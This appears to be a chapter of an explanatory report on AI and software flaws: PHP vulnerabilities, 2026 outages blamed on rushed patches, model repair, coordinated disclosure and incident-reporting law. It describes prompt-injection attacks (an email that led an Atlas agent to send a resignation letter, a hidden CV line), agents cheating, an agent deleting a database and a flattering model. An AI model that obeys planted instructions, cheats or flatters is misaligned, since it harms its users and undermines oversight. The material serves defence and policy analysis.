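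Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers and their partners prepared in private for about two months, but details leaked before the planned announcement. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out on October 21. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed.

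Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that officials from the United States to Japan told website owners to patch the flaws or consider taking their sites offline. Greig also reports that attackers were already trying tools they had written with the help of AI. Some services at Wikipedia and the message board 4chan went down until their operators patched them. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or older, so anyone still running one of those versions had no simple patch to install.

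The early attacks failed, but by October 27 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful ones (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Three days later, Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". The quick response may explain this, or the attack may have been harder to carry out than people feared. It isn't possible to tell which, because we don't know what would have happened without the warnings.

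The repair was also incomplete. On November 19 the project patched 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, warned that the measures people had taken in October did not protect against all of the new flaws, but knew of no attacks using them at that point. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the new patches corrected an October fix.

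### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several American systems failed within about a week. Flights stopped nationwide, millions of people lost access to Microsoft email, and customers of large banks had trouble reaching their money. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but the government denied it. A different explanation soon spread: organizations had broken their own systems while rushing to repair flaws that AI had found.

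The operators' explanations only partly fit this account. The table draws on *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) and, for the National Security Agency (NSA), on *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Operator | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, November 13 | New fiber-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
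| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking | A "software bug" |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| NSA | Network for classified information | Rushed fixes, according to unnamed sources |

Replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable does not repair a security flaw, so the grounding of flights doesn't belong in the explanation unless officials left something out. A "software bug" could equally be a mistake in a hurried patch or an ordinary mistake. Apple did not say what its update was for.

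The evidence is stronger for the banks and the NSA, though still indirect. Stanciuc relays a report in The Washington Sun, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked faulty patching to both the bank and NSA outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, described the outages as separate events "associated with maintenance and technical changes", a broader category than security patches. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin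 spoke of new technology on top of very old computer systems.

Experts disagreed about how much anyone had established. Arun Sundararajan of New York University found the official account plausible and told ABC News that tools for finding flaws had improved much faster than ways of fixing them. His colleague Vasant Dhar said "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the claim that patches had caused outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) called the causes unclear but quoted several specialists who thought hurried patching was a likely factor. A cluster of outages can also happen partly by chance, and after the first few, journalists report failures they might otherwise have ignored.

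The number of patches had certainly grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose that each fix independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a bank. The chance of at least one such break in a month is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 16 percent

with 170 fixes, and about 75 percent with 1,400. If staff also have less time to test each fix, the risk per fix rises as well. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, according to Forlini.

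It is therefore reasonable to believe that hurried repairs contributed to the failures at the banks and the NSA, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they caused the whole series.

### Exploitation and hurried repair

A serious flaw in widely used software can cause disruption when attackers exploit it, or when the people who depend on the software do damage themselves while trying to prevent an attack. Both happened in the PHP case, where attackers compromised some servers and owners took hundreds of sites offline. In November, the reported damage came from repair. CrowdStrike's file was a defensive update rather than a patch, and it reached customers quickly because new attacks require a fast response. As with Spectre, much of the known harm in these cases came from defensive measures.

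Each risk makes the other harder to manage. An operator who tests a patch for two weeks is less likely to break anything, but the flaw stays open during that time and attackers can use the released patch to find it. Installing the patch within hours fixes the flaw sooner but may bring down the system. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, was more critical, telling Forlini that the person who approves an AI's patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect.

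Operators could reduce the conflict by rushing fewer patches. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. Patches for many of the others could probably wait for normal testing. But that count includes only detected attacks, and the PHP bugs of 2024 would have seemed safe to leave.

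The November outages also show that organizations can fail in the same week without sharing a faulty component. The banks and the NSA may have had different bugs, but both were under pressure to repair a great many flaws quickly. That pressure is likely to grow as AI finds more flaws.

### What would make a model's flaw comparable

For a flaw in a learned model to cause a disruption on this scale, many organizations would have to depend on a few suppliers, and something would have to trigger the flaw at many of them within a short time. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, and Bommasani and colleagues noted that 700 companies used one firm, HireVue, to help screen job applicants. The supply of leading language models is just as concentrated, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even customers of rival suppliers encounter some of the same errors. An update could trigger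 a flaw at many customers at once, as could an attacker who placed a prompt injection on a web page that many companies' assistants read.

The model would also have to act automatically. Doctors can ignore a bad recommendation, and they will react to it differently, so the same flaw won't cause the same harm everywhere. An agent with permission to move money or delete records can act without anyone having the chance to stop it. PocketOS lost its database this way in nine seconds.

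Finally, users would have to lack a workable fallback. A bank that can return to last year's software, or to clerks who still know how to approve a loan, can switch off a faulty model and keep working, though more slowly. The fallback also needs enough capacity for everyone to use it at once. Waymo's stalled robotaxis had remote staff to help them, but the staff could not keep up.

Central hosting is the best argument that learned models will be safer than PHP in this respect. Millions of website owners had to find and install the PHP patch themselves, and some will never do so. A centrally hosted model needs only one fix, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. For failures that develop slowly and each do limited damage, this advantage may well outweigh the risk of having so many customers on one system.

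Central control helps less when the damage is fast. CrowdStrike controlled its updates centrally and withdrew the faulty file in 78 minutes, but this did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Central control also lets a faulty change reach everyone at once, unless the company releases it in stages. It offers no quick fix for a weakness such as prompt injection, which earlier versions of the model share, and it doesn't extend to copies of open-weight models. If the only safe response is to switch the model off, customers without a fallback still lose service.

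## Disclosure, repair and withdrawal after a flaw is found

In February 2018, a month after the publication of Meltdown and Spectre, 26 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits released *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Its open questions included what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, how developers should weigh a defense against the extra computing and lost accuracy it brings, who should hear about a vulnerability, and how long before publication they should hear.

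Developers now have several kinds of repair, but most of them are mitigations rather than patches.

### Repairs and how long they last

The times in the table are rough and assume that a company runs the model on its own servers.

| Repair | Time needed | What it can fix | What it may break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Failures that came with a recent change | Later improvements, including later repairs | See whether the failure stops in use |
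| Filter inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Recognizable attacks and bad answers | Harmless requests that look similar | Try unfamiliar attacks and count false alarms |
| Change the instructions | Hours to days | Habits the model can suppress | Performance on other tasks | Run broad tests with and without the change |
| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | Behavior that examples can correct | Unrelated behavior | Try new variants of the failure |
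| Retrain from the start | Months | Causes in the original data or design | Anything, since the result is a new model | Repeat every release test |
| Restrict what the system may do | Hours to days | The damage a failure can do | Useful functions | Attempt the forbidden actions |
| Withdraw the system | Hours | All further harm from copies the company controls | Everything people used it for | Confirm that no copy is running |

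Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, suits failures introduced by an update. OpenAI used it in 2025 to end the worst of GPT-4o's flattery in about a day. But restoring an old version also restores its flaws. If a company fixes a privacy leak in April and releases an update in May that makes its model give bad medical advice, returning to the March version would stop the bad advice but reopen the leak. OpenAI's staff had worried about flattery in GPT-4o before the faulty update, so the rollback probably returned the flattery to its earlier level rather than eliminating it.

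A filter is a separate program or model that blocks suspicious requests or bad answers. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a billion daily requests is an attack, and a filter catches 99 percent of attacks while wrongly blocking 1 harmless request in 1,000. It stops 9,900 of the 10,000 attacks. It also blocks about a million harmless requests, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocks are innocent. Attackers can also keep rewording an attack. If each wording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings succeeds is

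1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

EchoLeak got past filters that Microsoft had built against exactly this kind of attack.

Adding a sentence to a model's standing instructions is easy, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon's cloud division and SANS, a security-training organization, regard such instructions as suggestions. Most agents in Vaid's experiments ignored an instruction not to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Instructions are best for curbing habits that do little damage when they still occur, such as mentioning goblins.

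Fine-tuning changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of such repairs for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when they succeed.
2. This attacker model sends a draft to a simulator, which returns a record of what the browser agent would have done, including its reasoning.
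3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked and releases the new version to users.

One attack used an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. The attacker model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the repair, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company expects to keep repeating the cycle. KataGo is a reason for caution, because training it against known attacks left it open to new variants.

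To check a repair, a developer can first replay the input that caused the failure. If that input used to draw the bad answer 20 percent of the time, 14 clean replays in a row would be unlikely without an improvement, since

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04

A successful retest of the original input doesn't show that the repair works on a reworded one, so the developer also has to test variants. Tests of unrelated behavior matter too, because fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment and some remedies only hide it.

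Retraining from the start can remove a cause in the original data, but it is expensive and slow. It also cannot begin until someone finds the cause, which happened too late to prevent the goblin references in GPT-5.5.

Restrictions and withdrawal work as long as they stay in place. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company lifted its restrictions in June 2026. Withdrawal is easiest before anyone depends on a system, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their products would stop the failures, but the products would stop working too.

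### Flaws with no complete fix

Sometimes a repair exists but does more harm than the flaw. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix them only partly and may be expensive or make the system perform worse. Suppose that training a factory's camera system to resist altered pictures would raise its error rate on unaltered ones from 1 to 3 percent. If nobody has a motive to attack the cameras, the factory would be better off without the patch.

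Prompt injection presents a more basic obstacle. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing it with an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. The NCSC published the article in December 2025.

SQL injection is possible when a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command can then make the database carry it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

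Unlike a database, a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve them for an interview. The developer can label the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or search for suspicious phrases. These measures make the attack less likely to succeed, but they do not create that separation.

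David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the problem, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Six months after that, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, succeeded more than 30 percent of the time.

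These statements are credible partly because OpenAI sells the kind of agent the problem affects and would benefit if it could announce a fix. But they are expert judgments about current language models, and nobody has proved that every future design must have the same weakness.

OpenAI expects repeated attack and repair to make successful attacks steadily harder and more expensive. David C of the NCSC accepts that mitigations help, but advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. That advice is easier to follow before a product is in wide use. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

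### Limiting what a deceived assistant can reach

Even if developers can't prevent an assistant from being fooled, they can limit what it can do. David C compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges. The designer should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the assistant has, and consider how much harm that could do.

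The article recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the company's payroll records, because strangers may not open them. An ordinary program enforces the limit, so a persuasive email cannot override it. The "default-deny" approach that Pogorelec describes applies the same principle by letting an agent do only what its operator has explicitly allowed. A key limited in this way would have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, whatever the agent had guessed.

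These limits make an assistant less useful. For example, a manager may want one that compares a supplier's email with confidential contracts. The developer could have one model read the email and pass only an invoice number and an amount to a second system, which has access to the contracts but never receives the supplier's text. The supplier could still lie about the amount, but could no longer insert an instruction to send the contracts elsewhere. This works only if the developer knows in advance which facts the task requires.

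Users can also limit what an agent can access and do. OpenAI advises them to keep Atlas logged out of websites it doesn't need, give it specific tasks, and check what it asks to do before confirming a purchase or an email. The confirmations are probably the weakest part of this advice, since someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

Records of the agent's actions can help catch an attack early. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so David C recommends investigating failed attempts to use a tool. But access limits and records of tool use offer little protection when the harm is in the answer itself, as when a recruiter's assistant recommends the wrong candidate.

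### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The maker of an open-weight model can't remotely change or switch off other people's copies, and usually doesn't know who has them. Some users have fine-tuned the model and renamed it, so they may not realize that a warning about the original applies to their version. Anyone who wants the flaw, for example because it makes the safeguards easy to defeat, can keep the old file.

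The maker can still publish a corrected version, explain the flaw in the model's documentation and ask the main download sites to remove the old one. It can also supply a separate filter for companies that run the model, along with test inputs that show whether a fine-tuned copy has the flaw. These measures all depend on users' cooperation. A company that wants more control can offer a new model through its own servers for some months before releasing the weights, so that it can repair flaws that customers find in that time.

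European law makes some allowance for how providers release AI systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, a broad EU law on AI that took effect in stages from 2025. One amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including some systems that lack reasonable safeguards. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but what is reasonable depends partly on the method of release, and the text gives open-source release as an example.

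The European Commission gained the power to recall general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could make a company stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but it would not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

One advantage of open weights is that users can repair a model without waiting for its maker. A hospital, for example, could fine-tune its own copy years after the maker has lost interest. Customers of a hosted model depend entirely on the company to fix it, and they may be unable to tell whether the company has done so.

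### Coordinated disclosure for AI

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. The practice has developed over several decades in software security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that US regulators require it of medical device makers and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it of software manufacturers.

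Brundage and colleagues asked whether people should presume that AI systems are vulnerable until proven otherwise, which might make private disclosure unnecessary. Whether private disclosure helps depends on how specific the discovery is. Privately telling a company that its image classifier has adversarial examples achieves little, because researchers already know that such classifiers do. But Aim Labs' private report of EchoLeak gave Microsoft time to fix a specific vulnerability in Copilot before attackers could read about it.

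CSET argued that disclosure has to change because vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch their models. It said reports should focus on mitigations and reach users and their security teams as well as the vendor. A bank that knows its fraud detector is easy to fool can send large payments to a human reviewer even if the vendor never repairs the model. Because many systems adapt to each customer, the flaw may also differ from one customer to another, so CSET wanted reports to include a working attack that customers could try on their own copies.

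That recommendation is less convincing now. CSET considered attacks on machine learning brittle and saw them more as warnings than as practical threats. That was fair for many attacks on image classifiers, but a working prompt injection can be a few sentences that anyone can copy. Customers still need a way to test their systems, but they could get the working attack privately, while the public version describes only the weakness and the defenses.

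Cattell and colleagues wanted to extend disclosure beyond security. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope, which includes unfairness in a hiring model that no attacker could exploit. Such a flaw is harder to establish than a security hole because people expect learned systems to make some mistakes. For example, a spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one message that gets through, but an easy method for getting any message through is worth reporting.

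Some flaw reports need statistical evidence. Suppose a lender says its model wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants, and an outside group finds 8 wrong rejections among 50 good applicants from one town. Chance alone would produce at least 8 about 12 percent of the time, so the lender could reasonably ask for more evidence. If the group found 80 among 500, chance would be a very poor explanation, provided the group hadn't chosen the applicants because they had been rejected. Cattell and colleagues worry that a misleading report can damage trust in a good system, and that a company can dismiss a valid report by claiming the model is within its normal error rate.

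The proposed system has four main parts. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that states what the model is for and what it should not do. The stated scope can grow to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee. Automated checks help reproduce a reported flaw, and an independent panel settles disputes. Letting the scope grow matters because a company could otherwise avoid reports by describing its product narrowly. If millions of people ask a chatbot for medical advice, the company should not be able to dismiss reports about that advice just because the model card excludes it.

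In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers made a related case in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, calling for standard report forms, rules of conduct for outside testers, and disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also wanted shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. These proposals respond to the gaps that Piao and colleagues found in AI companies' reporting policies.

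The objections to such broad programs are mostly practical. Security teams already receive many poor reports, and a program that accepts every kind of bad answer could make the serious ones harder to find. A company might also have to investigate complaints about behavior it can't change. Standard forms and automated checks would help with the volume, but the panel would still have to make some contested moral judgments. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which apply complicated rules to billions of people. An outsider may not be able to tell whether one of these models has made an ordinary mistake or violated the rules.

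Users often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and once the company changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the failure. A quick repair can therefore destroy the best evidence that a flaw existed, so anyone reporting one should save the exact inputs, several outputs and the time of each.

### When one flaw affects many companies

Because an attack on one language model often works on others, whoever discovers it may need to inform several model makers, the cloud companies that host the models, and the firms that build products on them. Those firms may have added tools or data that make the flaw much more dangerous. If the discoverer tells only the model makers, a hospital or bank will not know to switch off a risky feature until the flaw is in the news.

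Telling everyone in advance makes a flaw harder to keep secret. Suppose each organization that knows about a flaw has a 1 percent chance per month of leaking it, independently of the others. Over three months, the chance of a leak is 14 percent if five organizations know and 78 percent if fifty do. The early publication of Meltdown and Spectre and the leak before the PHP patches show that the risk is real. A coordinator can reduce it by first telling those who can make a repair, and large users only shortly before publication.

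Delaying disclosure by some weeks usually makes sense when a patch is on the way. When no patch is coming, delay has less value, because attackers may find the flaw independently while users remain unaware of it. Publication is then justified if users can protect themselves, for example by removing an agent's access to email. It is harder to justify if the report would mainly help attackers, as with a sentence that makes an open-weight model explain how to build a weapon. The sentence would keep working on every unmodified copy of the model, so the finder would do better to describe the general weakness and give the exact wording only to people who need it for testing.

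OpenAI published its resignation-letter example after it had trained Atlas against the attack and updated its users' browsers. This gave other developers a concrete warning at fairly low risk. A company can fix a flaw before publishing it only if it finds the flaw before an attacker does and can update every copy.

### Legal duties to report

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. The table lists the main rules in the EU and two American states as of December 2026.

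| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Reporting rule applies, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
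| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Applies since January 2026 |
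| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU law include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadlines in the table are the latest allowed, and they run from when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. Under the amended law, some go to the AI Office instead, mainly when the same company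 made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule addresses part of the evidence problem with hosted models, but a company trying to stop ongoing harm may find it hard to separate investigation from repair.

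The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists as in force since August 2, 2026. It is doubtful how far anyone can enforce that duty yet, because the provisions that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was still missing in the summer of 2026, a year late, and several countries had not appointed their authorities.

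The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring model released in 2027 could therefore have a latent flaw for years without coming under the duty. A thorough redesign to remove the flaw might bring the model under the full rules, while a small mitigation might not, so its maker has a reason to prefer the mitigation.

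The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are further along. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the deadlines in the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and, within 60 days after the incident is resolved, a final report explaining the root cause and any related patterns, including near misses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must also monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

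California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single event. The only incident they must report even if no harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline.

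Few of the failures that developers have described since 2025 would clearly have met these conditions. EchoLeak had no known victims, and the faults in Claude mostly produced worse answers. An agent's deletion of a company's database might count as serious harm to property under the European rules, but not as a critical safety incident in California. Under these AI laws, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw before it causes harm can usually repair it or leave it in place without telling a regulator. American car makers, by contrast, have to report a safety defect even if it has injured nobody, which is why Waymo filed recalls over closed freeway lanes.
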